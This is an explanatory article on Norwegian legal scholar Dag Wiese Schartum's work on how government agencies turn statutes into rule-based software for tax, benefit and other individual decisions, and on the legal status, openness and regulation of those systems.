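# Dag Wiese Schartum on automated decisions in public administration

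## Schartum's subject: individual decisions made by government computers

Dag Wiese Schartum is a Norwegian legal scholar and professor at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law, in the University of Oslo's Faculty of Law. Since the late 1980s he has studied how government agencies turn statutes into software, and what happens to the law when that software decides how much a person owes in tax or receives in benefits. Most of the systems he writes about follow fixed rules that people wrote in advance.

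Schartum is interested in a part of the process that gets little public attention. After parliament passes an act on, say, child benefits, a project group of agency staff and outside experts interprets the legal sources, settles what each provision means and writes the resulting rules as a computer program. Schartum calls this step transformation. The agency then applies the program to everyone who comes under the act. Much of his work rests on the view that transformation is legal work and needs lawyers as well as programmers.

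### The center, Jon Bing and Schartum's main works

The jurists Knut Selmer and Jon Bing founded the research center in 1970 as a small section on electronic data processing. Its staff worked on privacy, computer tools for lawyers and technology law. Lovdata, the foundation that runs a large Norwegian database of statutes and judgments, grew out of the same group.

Bing published on automation-friendly legislation in 1977, more than a decade before Schartum took up the subject. Such legislation is written in ordinary language but designed so that a computer can apply it. Schartum's *Law and algorithms in the public domain* (2016) traces "computer-conscious law-making" back to the 1970s and adds that it has never been a high priority. He has kept using the older term, for instance in the presentation *Automatiseringsvennlig lovgivning* (Schartum 2019). But he came to the subject by looking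 at what agencies did with statutes that nobody had designed for computers.

Schartum's doctoral thesis of 1993, *Rettssikkerhet og systemutvikling i offentlig forvaltning* (roughly, "The rule of law and systems development in public administration"), was about individual decisions made by government computers. It drew largely on empirical material about how officials in Norwegian central government turned legislation into code. Schartum wanted to identify and discuss the legally relevant parts of that work, and he mostly did not tell the agencies how to do it.

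The advice came later, from his teaching. In 1994 he founded a master's programme in public administration informatics, and in 1998 he finished a provisional textbook for it, which he revised lightly in 2000 and rewrote completely in 2011 and 2012. The result was *Fra lovtekst til programkode* (2012), "From statutory text to program code", a manuscript of some 180 pages. He observed that computer science had plenty of models for developing systems, but none that dealt specifically with the legal questions developers have to answer. He offered the manuscript as a contribution to a legal method of systems development, and called this edition provisional too.

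Schartum's best-known writing in English covers the same subject for a wider readership. The 2016 article is about democracy, and what happens to openness when an agency makes important legal choices inside a software project. "From Facts to Decision Data" deals with the factual basis of automated decisions. It appeared in the volume *50 years of Law and IT* in November 2018, according to the list *Articles by Dag Wiese Schartum* at lawpub.se. "From Legal Sources to Programming Code" (2020), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, is the longest of the three.

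He chaired the center in 2008, according to the byline of his report *Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law* (2008), and sat on the Norwegian Privacy Commission that reported in 2022. In December 2024, an author's note in the Nordic law and technology journal Lov&Data (2024) described him as a professor at the center who still ran the master's programme and worked mainly on automation-friendly legislation, automated legal decisions and privacy. The article above the note traces the rights of people in data registers over fifty years. In 2025 he published a book, *Lovgivning i et digitalt samfunn* ("Legislation in a digital society"), whose subtitle refers to using statutes both to promote the algorithms and to tame them. He also published an article drawn from the book in Lov&Data (2025).

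### What a legal decision system is

Schartum considers only systems that produce individual decisions (*enkeltvedtak*), a term from Norway's Public Administration Act of 1967. Weitzenboeck explains in *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that an individual decision is one made in the exercise of public authority that determines the rights or duties of one or more specified private persons. Tax assessments and awards of sick pay are individual decisions, but regulations are not, because they bind an open-ended group.

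Schartum treats a decision as an exercise of public authority whether it gives something or takes something away. He does so because a benefit can fall short of what the person needs, and when an agency gives one applicant a scarce nursing-home place, another applicant goes without.

Most of the decisions Schartum has in mind come from mass administration, which is government work with very large numbers of similar cases. The usual examples are taxes, pensions and social benefits, and he notes that the legislation behind them is often highly complex. An agency with millions of cases and a complicated statute has strong reasons to want a computer that works quickly and treats everyone alike. In mass administration, one agency also commonly runs a whole scheme on one system. Norway, for instance, has a single system for calculating student loans and grants, while the social services act is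 applied by municipalities and allows for several systems.

A legal decision system is a computer system that contains legal rules as program code and uses them to decide individual cases, wholly or largely without an official. In his 2012 manuscript, Schartum distinguishes this from a text system, a legal database such as Lovdata. A text system holds the authentic texts of statutes and judgments and lets people search them. Someone who looks up the National Insurance Act in Lovdata still has to work out what it means for the case at hand. In a decision system, the developers have already interpreted the rules for every case, and the computer applies their interpretation.

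In a well-run project, the text system and the decision system are connected. Schartum wants the developers to collect and organise the sources in a text system before they start on the decision system, because he requires every legal rule in the code to have an explicit basis in an authentic source. He also wants them to use words from the statute in the screens, forms and explanations that users see.

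Decision systems are harder to distinguish from decision support, in which a program may check a few conditions or work out an amount before an official decides. Schartum admits that there is no clear line between the two, since automation comes in every degree from slight to total, and he regards the choice of term as largely a matter of convenience. He would usually call a system a decision system if no official has a substantial and real influence on the result. This would presumably include a system whose proposals an official always approves without considering them.

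Full automation lies at the far end of this scale, and his conditions for it are strict. The facts of the case must come only from digital sources that the developers selected in advance, such as the population register or the tax administration's income figures. The program must process those facts by fixed rules, with nobody able to influence the outcome of the particular case. The definition therefore covers how the facts are gathered as well as how the law is applied to them, so an online form in which applicants enter their own circumstances fits it rather badly, even if no official reads the form.

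European data protection law uses a different test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based "solely on automated processing", and the test in the official guidelines that Weitzenboeck cites is whether someone with the authority and competence to change the decision actually oversees it. A decision on typed-in facts could easily count as solely automated under the GDPR without meeting Schartum's test.

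### From housing benefit in 1972 to the present

Schartum describes the Housing Benefit System of 1972 as the first fully automated legal decision process in Norwegian government, with no human assessment. The system handled state support for people's housing costs. Weitzenboeck also calls housing benefit the first totally automated routine, but relies partly on Schartum for this claim.

Schartum has described the spread of automation since then both by system and by case. In 2012 he wrote that fully automated decisions would exist in only a small minority of decision systems. Four years later he wrote that processing without human assessment was a reality for the great majority of cases. These statements are compatible because a handful of very large systems can account for most of the cases. Even in those systems, by his description, the cases handled without human involvement are the "trivial"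 ones.

Figures on the share of decisions that are fully automated in particular schemes are scarce and somewhat old. Drawing on Schartum's 2020 work, Weitzenboeck reports that most tax decisions on individuals, more than 70 percent of applications to the State Educational Loan Fund and most applications for housing benefit are decided entirely by automated means.

The 2025 annual address of the Norwegian Bar Association (Advokatforeningen), *Nye systemer, gamle prinsipper*, gives a newer survey, without percentages. It lists today's tax return among the gains from automation. Nav, the labour and welfare agency, has automated its handling of old-age pensions, and its system Speil processes two million applications for sick pay a year. Automation has also spread well beyond the taxes and pensions with which mass administration began. At the immigration directorate, UDI, a system called Ada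 issues decisions in family reunification cases when they favour the applicant.

According to Advokatforeningen, the public sector has so far automated without using much AI, and the Office of the Auditor General criticised the state in 2024 for being slow to adopt it. Schartum's account of rules written by people and fixed in code therefore still fits most of the systems Norwegian agencies run.

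### *Rettssikkerhet* and the case for automation

Schartum judges these systems by *rettssikkerhet*, the Norwegian rule-of-law ideal for the exercise of public power. Legal writers define the word differently. In the 2012 manuscript, Schartum uses it to mean only that individual decisions should be legally correct and predictable.

A correct decision is one that follows the law in force, by which Schartum means one that the courts, and ultimately the Supreme Court, would probably endorse. The great majority of cases never reach a court, so this is hard to verify directly. He therefore uses as an indicator whether the decision-maker applied recognised legal method. Predictability means that people who know the rules should independently reach the same result, which requires treating like cases alike.

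Both elements are ideals, and legislation only requires agencies to take certain steps towards them. These include the duties to guide and notify people, prepare cases properly and give reasons, as well as the right to appeal. Schartum calls them guarantees of *rettssikkerhet* and stresses that they are minimum requirements. An agency may do more, and he presents his own method for developing systems as one way to do so.

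Schartum says he has a fundamentally positive view of automated case processing, although he lists ways in which automated decisions go wrong. He wants to find and remedy the problems, and to foresee new ones before they cause errors, because people's trust in digital government depends on it. He does not claim that the problems are worse than those of manual work.

Schartum also thinks that comparing the two is often pointless. The largest agencies have used automated routines for half a century, and some of the schemes they run were introduced after the computers. National insurance once used broad income classes and switched to exact figures for each person at about the time computers arrived. He thinks modern taxation and social insurance would not be feasible without computers. The summary of his 2020 chapter accordingly treats the use of computers in public administration as settled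 and focuses on how they should be used.

Schartum compares manual and automated processing only in their prospects for improvement. To get correct results from manual processing, an agency has to train many officials and check their work. With an automated system, it has to train and check the fairly small group that develops it. An official who usually decides correctly can still make a mistake on a bad day, whereas a correct system gives the correct result in every case it handles.

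Schartum offers this as an assumption and does not report error rates from before and after automation. He also qualifies it by writing that the agency "only" has to train the developers, putting the word in quotation marks because people with the right competence are hard to find and computer specialists without particular insight into law dominate such projects.

But an error in the code can affect every case to which the faulty rule applies. In 2025, for example, the Parliamentary Ombud found that some of Speil's calculations conflicted with the National Insurance Act, so Nav may pay too much or too little sick pay. According to Advokatforeningen, the Ombud also found that Speil had no function for measuring how many of its decisions people appealed. A small group of developers may well be easier to check than thousands of officials, but somebody has to check them, and Advokatforeningen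 complains that control of the administration has so far worked mainly through individual cases.

A fully automated system always treats cases with the same description equally, and to that extent it supports predictability, but Schartum cautions that the description may leave out something legally relevant. Suppose that a statute gives more support to a parent who has a child every other week than to one whose child only visits, and that the system only records whether the child is registered at the parent's address. Both parents would then get the same answer, and for one of them it would be wrong. Schartum describes this as equal treatment on the system's terms. To avoid it, the system must be able to record the legally relevant peculiarities of each case, and the developers have to work out what those are before the first real case comes in.

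## Turning legislation into program code

In his 2012 manuscript, Schartum set out a step-by-step procedure for turning legislation into program code. He described it more briefly in *From Algorithmic Law to Automation-friendly Legislation* (2016), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, where he counted at least nine steps.

### From legal sources to an approved system

The project group first collects the legal sources: the statute and its regulations, the preparatory works, court judgments and the agency's own leading decisions. It marks every statutory definition and cross-reference, so that a reader can go straight from a defined word to its definition. Schartum thinks that people without much legal training can do most of this. He adds that the work also involves some interpretation, since a word may have a meaning defined elsewhere even where the text does not say so.

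Lawyers then interpret the sources. They start with the statutes and regulations, which usually cover most of the legal questions in an area of administration, and turn to judgments and preparatory works for the detail. Some questions remain doubtful even then, but the group still has to answer them. Schartum calls its choices legal system decisions.

The legal requirements specification states in detail which legal questions the system must handle and how it must answer each one. It includes all the answers, even the obvious ones, because the programmers need them too. Schartum suggests writing much of it in pseudocode, ordinary language laid out like a program, so that lawyers and programmers can work from the same text. They will also need to talk, but whatever they agree on must go into the specification.

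The programmers build the system from the specification. Their work may lead the lawyers to change their minds about a legal question. The programmers may also find that a register the specification names as a source of information is technically unusable, and take the information from another register. In both cases the group corrects the specification, which should always match the system as built.

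The group then tests the system by running a variety of cases through it, deciding the same cases by hand and comparing the results. Once the programmers can confirm, point by point, that the system follows the specification, the agency approves it as legally correct and puts it into use.

In the SCL article, Schartum writes that legal experts cannot check whether program code follows the specification, because of the code's meaning, syntax and sheer volume. They have to rely on the specification method, their conversations with the programmers, and tests. But the tests cover only some of the possible paths through a large system, and he accepts that much uncertainty about its legal correctness will often remain. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions, for example, give more than a million combinations, which is too many to decide by hand.

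Testing can also miss errors that better programming would not prevent. If the lawyers who wrote the specification also decide the test cases by hand, any misreading of the statute will affect both their decisions and the program's, and the test will miss it. It seems sensible to have lawyers from outside the project decide these cases.

The work continues after approval because the law keeps changing. Schartum cites a survey of systems at 11 state agencies, in which most agencies estimated that new legislation required changes one to five times a year. He also cites a study that found 79 amendments to the provisions on parental benefit from 1997 to 2011. After each amendment, the group has to return to the sources and the specification.

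### Answering every question in advance

Schartum uses the example of a Mrs Nilsen, who claims unemployment benefit, to show how interpreting law for a computer system differs from ordinary interpretation. An official handling her claim need only answer the legal questions it raises, and can leave other questions until other people's claims raise them. Schartum calls this case-driven interpretation. Developers need system-driven interpretation, which means finding and settling every legal question that may arise before anyone uses the system, because it has to be ready for all claimants. In ordinary legal practice, Schartum points out, this process takes years or decades, and some questions never come up before parliament repeals the act.

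The rules on unemployment benefit are a good example. As Schartum described them, the agency calculated the benefit from the claimant's earnings in the last calendar year or from the average of the last three years, whichever was better. The provision did not cover a claimant with figures for only two years. Suppose Mrs Nilsen earned 100,000 kroner last year and 500,000 the year before, and has no earlier figures. The agency could use only last year's 100,000, average the two years to get 300,000, or divide the total by three, as if there had been a third year, to get 200,000. An official would choose when such a claim arrived. An early version of the automated routine always divided by three, which Schartum remarks is not obviously right.

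In Schartum's view, lawyers know how to resolve a question of interpretation once they have identified it, but they lack an adequate method for listing all the questions a text may raise. He therefore borrows from systems development and has the lawyers go through the statute element by element. He offers this as a contribution to solving the problem, and when he wrote in 2016 that developers must resolve "all" possible interpretations, he put "all" in quotation marks. His caution seems right, because a systematic reading will uncover ambiguities in the wording but cannot guarantee that anyone has thought of every kind of situation to which it may apply.

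The lawyers then answer the questions they have listed, largely by ordinary legal method. But many of the questions are so detailed, or so rare in practice, that no judgment or preparatory work deals with them. The lawyers then give more weight to the purpose of the statute and to practical consequences, including cost. For example, an agency may need information similar to what another agency already holds in machine-readable form, though the two agencies' definitions may differ slightly. If there are tenable legal arguments for treating the definitions as the same, the first agency will readily do so, because it can then collect the data automatically. Similarly, Schartum expects an agency that has to decide who is a "retired person" to choose some combination of the pension registers it can access.

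Schartum accepts this as long as the cheaper reading is fully defensible in law. Simpler code also carries less risk of error, so he thinks rejecting the simplest of several correct solutions requires good arguments. Fairness may be one such argument, and may even be a reason not to automate the matter at all. He is more worried in his later SCL article, where he warns that project groups may be tempted to choose dubious interpretations to satisfy the political demand for automation. The people who judge whether a convenient reading is defensible belong to the project that would benefit from it.

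### The cash-for-care benefit as a rule

The specification consists mainly of two analyses. The information analysis identifies each type of data that the system needs and establishes what it means in law. The process analysis establishes what the system must do with the data: which conditions it tests, what it calculates and which data it exchanges with others. Schartum demonstrates both on the Cash-for-Care Act, which gives money to families whose small children do not attend a publicly funded kindergarten, or attend one only part-time. In the wording he quoted in 2012, the main condition in § 2 comes out roughly like this:

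```
IF    the child is between 1 and 3 years old
AND   the child is resident in the realm
AND   the child makes no use, or only partial use, of a
      kindergarten place with public operating grants
THEN  grant cash-for-care benefit
```

The information analysis turns the conditions into a list of data types with provisional names. Some are easy to overlook, such as the child's identity, which the section does not mention but which is needed to work out the child's age.

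"Resident in the realm" causes the most trouble. Under the act, a child is resident after staying in Norway for more than 12 months, or if the child is going to stay that long. A temporary stay abroad of up to three months does not interrupt residence. The system therefore needs data on past stays, planned stays and temporary absences, but a population register may not record how long someone intends to stay. The developers also have to decide what makes an absence temporary, and whether two absences of two months each count separately or together.

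Other sections add to the condition. Children who live with an employee of a foreign mission do not qualify, unless the employee is a Norwegian citizen, or lives permanently in Norway and pays Norwegian tax on the earnings. An exception for some children of a posted employee's spouse or partner depends on whether the spouse or partner supports the child and earns more than a certain amount. To decide whether a two-year-old qualifies, the developers may have to define "foreign mission", "permanently resident" and "earned income".

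Schartum says it is obvious where someone lives in 90 percent of cases, evidently as a rough illustration. An official could deal with the rest as they came up, but developers have to define fully what it means to live somewhere at the outset, because they cannot choose a data source until they have done so.

For the process analysis, the lawyers look for calculations and logical operations that ordinary legal prose often leaves implicit. One section of the National Insurance Act lists four requirements for being a genuine jobseeker without putting "and" between them, although a claimant must meet all four. The cash-for-care rates are much clearer, and Schartum calls these provisions exemplary. A family receives 80 percent of the full amount if the agreed kindergarten time is up to 8 hours a week and 60 percent if it is from 9 to 16 hours. The rate continues to fall in steps until the benefit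 ends at 33 hours. But eight and a half hours falls between the first two steps, so unless kindergartens agree only on whole hours, the developers have to decide which rate applies.

Schartum's worked table gives the length of the child's stay in Norway as between 0 and 12 months, although the act requires more than 12. He may have meant only the period that the program has to count, but a programmer who read it as the condition would exclude the children the act covers.

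### How facts become decision data

A correct rule still gives a wrong decision if the system has the wrong facts. In *From Facts to Decision Data*, Schartum describes three operations that turn a circumstance in someone's life into decision data, the data the system bases its decision on. Someone has to interpret the statute's description of the fact, assess the real situation, and record the result in a form the system accepts.

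His main example is a rule that applies to people who "support a child" under 18. An official who is unsure whether a stepfather supports a 17-year-old with an income of her own can leave the question open, look at the rest of the case and then make an overall judgment. A computer system may have a field that accepts only "yes" or "no", but not "do not know". The preparatory works and the purpose of the act might also support treating certain disabled 18-year-olds, in rare instances, like younger children, but a system with such a field cannot take the disability into account.

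If the agency still treats the system as legally valid, the design of a data field has ruled out an interpretation that the legislator left open. Schartum considers this unacceptable because people would then always have grounds to complain or to demand manual processing. One remedy is to send unusual cases to an official. Schartum recommends this elsewhere, along with automatic warnings about improbable entries, such as more than ten dependent children. But the system can sort cases only by what it records. If it records neither the disability nor any sign that the applicant was in doubt, the case will look like an ordinary "no".

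Recording the facts anew in every case takes a lot of work, so agencies look for data that already exist. They can reuse data on which an earlier decision was based, such as the income figures behind a tax assessment, but only if "income" means the same in the tax statute and the statute governing the new decision. They can also use the result of an earlier decision. When the immigration directorate grants someone citizenship, the decision is binding, so Schartum regards such data as more stable and reliable than data on which a decision was merely based. Public registers are another source. Norwegians have a legal duty to report a change of address to the Population Register, so it is easier to justify using the registered address to decide housing benefit.

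Self-service moves the work to the applicants, who interpret the rules and enter the facts themselves. This saves the agency money, but some people cannot or will not use such a service, others will misunderstand a difficult question, and a few may be tempted to distort their answers. Schartum expects self-service to remain a supplementary source of facts. A badly designed form can also stop people from applying. His example is a form with codes for Norwegian, foreign and stateless applicants but none for dual citizens. He thinks an agency could hardly defend refusing to let a dual citizen finish the form.

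There is some evidence that this happens. In *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning* ("Reliable and trustworthy digital welfare administration"), a study of Nav by Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues (2026), a Nav director says that applicants who could not document their claim used to get a rejection, which they could appeal. Now, the director says, they cannot send the application.

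Sensors could supply data without anyone assessing the facts of the particular case. Schartum gives two illustrations of what the technology might allow. To become Norwegian citizens, applicants had to have lived in the country for at least seven years, with no more than two months abroad in any calendar year, and GPS data could help show whether they met this requirement. He also imagines a system that uses wearable biosensors, movement logs and medical statistics to declare people on sick leave fit for work.

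Schartum argues that automation is rarely total at present. Even a system that meets his strict definition of full automation usually depends on an earlier human assessment, such as an employer's report of a salary or an official's decision on citizenship. Any mistake in that assessment affects every decision that reuses the data. Sensors would only partly remove this dependence, because people would still have to decide beforehand which measurements count as which legal facts.

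### How Nav develops its systems today

Köhler-Olsen and colleagues, including Weitzenboeck, observed Nav's development teams in 2023 and part of 2024. One team was building a new system for work assessment allowance, a benefit for people whose illness has reduced their capacity to work. Nav develops such systems by the agile method, in which a team of lawyers, programmers and others builds, tests and releases the system in small parts, typically in one to four weeks each. Schartum's procedure allows corrections along the way, but it settles the legal questions before the system goes into use.

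Much of what the researchers saw nevertheless resembles Schartum's procedure, and they describe it using his concept of system-driven interpretation. In rule-specification meetings, the lawyers went through the National Insurance Act section by section and word by word. The programmers asked questions, and the group discussed the order in which the system should test the conditions. In other meetings, participants compared the law with what Nav's offices did. When the lawyers asked in those meetings how officials understood "reasonable grounds", they got widely differing examples.

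The team also held information-analysis meetings to establish which data each condition required and whether Nav could lawfully obtain them. Although the lawyers had already interpreted the conditions, the participants often had to start over. One two-hour meeting covered 10 conditions and left 180, which would take another 36 hours at that pace.

The programmers influenced the interpretation, much as Schartum had predicted. One lawyer told Köhler-Olsen and colleagues that the programmers would ask whether the team could "turn" a section a little, because this would bring many gains. The lawyer enjoyed these discussions, and changed position only after considering whether the law gave grounds for it or laid down an absolute rule. This is somewhat reassuring about the temptation to adopt dubious readings, but it is one lawyer's account of a team that by all descriptions worked well together.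 In another project at Nav, the specification followed the case officers' understanding of the law instead of the lawyers', and the case officers turned out to be wrong.

The programmers' and lawyers' ways of working conflicted over timing. Agile development lets a team program and release something before making a final choice, and the programmers wanted to know what was "good enough" for now. The lawyers objected that real people's cases would go through the unfinished version. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues side with the lawyers but allow work in stages, provided each release deals fully and correctly with one type of case. Special rules, for example on students, can wait until the lawyers have clarified them.

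When the team could not resolve a doubt or lacked good enough data, it left that type of case to an official. This makes system-driven interpretation less daunting because the developers do not have to answer every question themselves, though they still have to notice that there is a question. The researchers saw lawyers and others grow uneasy when they had to settle the meaning of a term whose outer limits they could not foresee.

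The gap in legal method that Schartum described also seems to persist. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues found no common method at Nav for deciding which questions a team should ask, in what order, or at which level of the organisation they should be answered. Fundamental legal questions therefore ended up with teams that had deadlines to meet. After the researchers made these observations, Nav reorganised in May 2025 to bring legal and technical work closer together, so practice may have improved. As of May 2026, Nav did not use AI to apply the law, though it used it for other tasks, including programming.

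Schartum's procedure assumes that an agency that discovers an error can correct both the specification and the code, but this can be difficult in older systems. Nav's pension system, PESYS, is so interconnected that a change in one place requires changes elsewhere, and staff told the researchers that they could not meet all the legal requirements within it. The lawyers could identify the shortcoming, but staff kept the system running because pensions still had to be paid.

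## The legal status and openness of rules in code

When an agency writes its interpretation of a statute into a program and runs every case through it, that act has legal effect. Under Norwegian law, the procedure the agency must follow depends on the kind of act. An agency that issues a regulation must consult the public and publish the result. When it makes an individual decision, it must give reasons and accept appeals. Only unwritten rules govern internal instructions to staff.

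### A new form of public authority

In the 2012 manuscript, Schartum starts from the difference between ordinary language and programming language. People can usually read a statute in several ways, but a computer can execute a program in only one. The rule in the code is therefore not quite the rule in the statute, because someone has chosen one reading. If an agency decides that this reading shall apply, it has made a legal decision. It exercises public authority once it uses the program on real cases, but not when it tests the program on invented ones.

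Programming a vague provision requires choosing one reading of it, as an official does when applying it. But system-driven interpretation fixes that reading for all future cases, and Schartum says the work then resembles making detailed rules as much as applying them.

Schartum compares the decision to adopt such a reading with three kinds of act. It looks most like a regulation, since it settles the rights and duties of an open-ended group. But an agency needs statutory authority to issue binding rules, and parliament usually grants this only on selected points, not for the whole act that the agency is programming. Schartum adds that public consultation on code or pseudocode would be quite impractical, and that agencies have not treated code as regulations. These last two points seem weaker, because neither inconvenience nor past practice exempts an agency from the rules on regulations.

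The resemblance to an individual decision is strongest when everything is automated, including the collection of facts. The system then already contains the result of every future case as a "potential" individual decision, which appears when somebody runs the case. Schartum still rejects the classification because the code only implies these results. The new Public Administration Act gives a further reason to reject it. The text parliament adopted, Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025), defines an individual decision as one that also concludes a case or part of a case, and choosing how a program interprets a rule does not do that.

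Finally, a program differs from an instruction, which binds subordinates within a hierarchy and which an agency cannot use to impose duties on citizens. A program directs a machine, and its output often goes straight to the citizen as a decision. Schartum concludes that deciding the legal content of a system is a "new" form of public authority, on a par with the old ones. The statutory procedures for the old forms do not apply to it directly, but the general principles behind them do.

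Schartum reserves the term "legal system decision" for choices on doubtful questions, since treating every obvious reading as a separate decision would be pointless. Such a choice may resolve a doubt about interpretation, settle how the system should handle discretion, or add a rule where the existing ones leave a gap. Because people may later dispute these choices, he wants the agency to give reasons for all of them, and fuller reasons for the harder ones.

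Legal system decisions also differ from one another. An agency may program the interpretation it thinks best supported while accepting that appeals could be decided differently. Such a decision resembles an instruction. If the agency instead regards its interpretation as complete and correct, with no exceptions, the decision is closer to a regulation. Schartum's impression is that many legal system decisions fall between a regulation and an individual decision. He gives weight to what the agency intends by its choice. This test is awkward because two agencies could run identical code and yet have made legally different decisions.

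### Eckhoff, Graver and the question of who decides

Two leading Norwegian scholars of administrative law responded to earlier versions of the argument. By Schartum's account, Torstein Eckhoff largely agreed in 1992 that program code cannot normally count as a regulation. In 1994, Hans Petter Graver rejected Schartum's initial view that programs could be seen as instructions, and proposed treating these aspects of system development as factual acts. A factual act is something an agency does that does not itself determine anyone's rights, such as repairing a road.

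Schartum's 2012 text gives up much of the comparison with instructions but does not adopt Graver's alternative. They disagree about when the law is applied. If development is a factual act, the legally important event is the decision in Mrs Nilsen's case, which she can appeal, and the program is a tool, much like a calculator. Schartum would presumably reply that by the time her case arrives, nobody is left to decide the legal question. The right to appeal still protects her, but only if she suspects that the general rule is wrong, and it does not help people who never complain.

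The choice between these views affects appeals at Nav. The lawyers' union Juristforbundet describes the arrangement in its input to the justice ministry, *Kvittering på innsendt svar på Forskrift om automatisert saksbehandling i forvaltningen* (2025). Nav's directorate develops, programs and runs the automated systems, but the power to decide is still considered to lie with the subordinate office that normally handles such cases. Complaints go to Nav Klageinstans, which is now part of the directorate. If making the legal choices in the system counts as exercising authority, the directorate is hearing complaints about its own decisions. On Graver's view, the subordinate office has made the decision and a higher body reviews it, as the law intends. Juristforbundet wants a regulation to settle which body counts as the decision-maker.

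### When old code counts as a source of law

Norwegian lawyers may give weight to an agency's settled practice when they interpret a statute. They have mostly looked at leading decisions in appeal cases, because reading thousands of ordinary files takes too long. Schartum points out that a program can show relatively quickly and reliably how an agency has handled a question in many cases. He therefore accepts existing code as a possible source of law when developers are in doubt.

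He mentions three occasions for this. An agency may be replacing its own system, a municipality may look at how others have programmed the same rules, or developers may need an answer to a question that arises in many fields. For example, several Norwegian regulations use the term "working week", and it may be unclear whether this means five days.

If no other source answers the question, the solution in the code can prevail fairly easily, although code has modest weight in general. If other sources point the other way, Schartum looks at four things:

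- whether the solution has been generally known;
- how many cases it has covered;
- how long it has been in use, with more than a year as a rough guide;
- whether it rests on legal reasons or was merely convenient to program.

A very large batch of cases run within a day should not normally carry much weight. Developers also must not copy old code without checking it, because those responsible for the system's legal content must be able to vouch for it.

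These conditions partly answer the objection that an agency could turn its own mistake into law by repeating it. The early unemployment benefit routine that always divided by three would gain little weight if a programmer had chosen the divisor for convenience. But Schartum's fourth condition cannot be checked without a record of why such choices were made. *Kan være uklart hvilke juridiske tolkninger Navs koding av regelverket bygger på* (Kristiansen, 2026) reports on the Nav study by Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues, which found that documentation is sometimes deficient and that it can be unclear which legal interpretations the code builds on. Fossestøl calls the lack of a common method potentially very serious, because a team's choices affect all similar cases.

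### "Hidden" quasi-legislation and three ways to publish it

In his 2016 article, Schartum classifies the act and then discusses its place in a democracy. Parliament debates a bill in the open, but few people know about the legal choices the project group makes afterwards, which he calls "hidden" quasi-legislation.

Agencies have long issued circulars telling officials how to read a statute. Like rules in code, these are general and not formally binding on citizens. Schartum sees two differences. Circulars typically draw on problems that have already come up, whereas developers write the rules in code before the first case. An official can also depart from a circular, but a computer always follows the code. He describes Norwegian systems as normally "quasi-binding", meaning that they express only the government's view of the law but are binding in practice.

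Unless the agency documents the rules, the system becomes a black box. The term usually means that an observer can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Schartum argues that full automation hides even more. The system collects information from other registers, so the person concerned may not see what goes in. People see the decision in their own case but not necessarily the other results, such as copies of their data sent to other authorities.

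Schartum wants the detailed rules to be public, whether one calls the process legislation or merely application of the law. He describes three forms in which an agency could publish them.

An explanation in ordinary language would typically cover the most important legal choices. Most people could read it, but it would be less precise than the code. The agency would also decide which choices are important, and it might leave out one that looks minor to the developers but matters a great deal to a small group.

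Pseudocode from the legal requirements specification is much more exact. Once the agency has confirmed that the program follows the specification, the pseudocode shows the rules actually in use. It is also far longer and more detailed, so Schartum considers it suitable mainly for experts and people with a particular need to understand the system.

The source code is complete and accurate, but hardly anyone can read it. Software often generates it from a specification, and the result isn't designed for human readers. Schartum doubts that hundreds or thousands of lines of code would create much openness.

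An agency could, and probably should, publish the rules in more than one form. A short explanation helps a claimant see that the system counts only registered addresses, for example, but her lawyer would need the pseudocode to find out how it treats someone who has moved twice in a year.

### The right to an explanation

Under § 22 of Norway's old Personal Data Act, a person could demand an account of the rules in a computer program that had made a fully automated decision. Another section gave a right to manual processing. Schartum concluded that an agency choosing full automation therefore had to document the legal content of its system, and would need his method or something like it to comply. The act lapsed in 2018, when Norway brought in the GDPR.

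Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The EU Court of Justice has read both articles broadly in cases about private credit assessment. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by calculating a score if a lender relies heavily on that score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By the same reasoning, a public system's proposal could count as an automated decision if officials nearly always follow it. This brings European law closer to Schartum's test of whether an official has a real influence on the result.

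In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025, the court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Source code alone would clearly fail this test, and long pseudocode probably would too. The right belongs only to the person whose data the system has used, so a researcher or journalist who wants to know how an agency interprets the National Insurance Act cannot rely on it.

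### The new Public Administration Act

The act of 2025 contains a more general duty in § 13. An agency must document the legal content of its automated case-processing systems and publish the documentation unless special considerations weigh against it. This duty applies even if nobody has received a decision or asked for the documents. It also covers automated systems generally, while the old § 22 was limited to fully automated decisions.

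Two other sections cover the decisions themselves. Section 11 confirms that agencies may automate their work if they meet the ordinary procedural requirements, but that they need specific legal authority for decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Section 12 gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions and to have a human check them. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Lov om saksbehandlingen i offentlig forvaltning (forvaltningsloven)*, the justice committee stresses that the right to an explanation can also apply where the automated decision is only one part of an individual decision but provides central support for it. On the Ombud's advice, the committee also extended the required safeguards against discrimination to cover unjustified differences in treatment generally, for instance those based on income or place of residence.

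None of these sections was in force in December 2026. The new act is dated 20 June 2025 (Lovdata, *Act on the Procedures in Public Administration (Public Administration Act)*, 2025), but *Ny forvaltningslov* (Pedersen, 2026), a presentation from a county governor's office, says it takes effect in 2027. Until then, the 1967 act applies, and it has no special rules on automated decisions. A committee majority wants the government to evaluate the new rules within three years after they take effect.

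In the 2025–2026 session, a committee majority in Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, backed an express legal basis for fully automated decisions on housing benefit. The State Housing Bank makes just over 1.5 million individual decisions on this benefit a year. The majority saw the bill as mainly a technical and legal tidying-up.

The new act does not settle the question to which Schartum gave most attention, which is how an agency should make its legal choices when developing a system. It has no rules on who may make these choices, whom the agency must consult or whether it must give reasons. Nav had complained that the 2019 draft of the act did not regulate system development. The final text allows the government to do so by regulation, and in September 2025 the justice ministry invited suggestions while it was still investigating what the regulation should contain. In its reply, *Høringsinnspill*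 (2025), the Ombud (Sivilombudet) welcomed the chance to comment at that stage.

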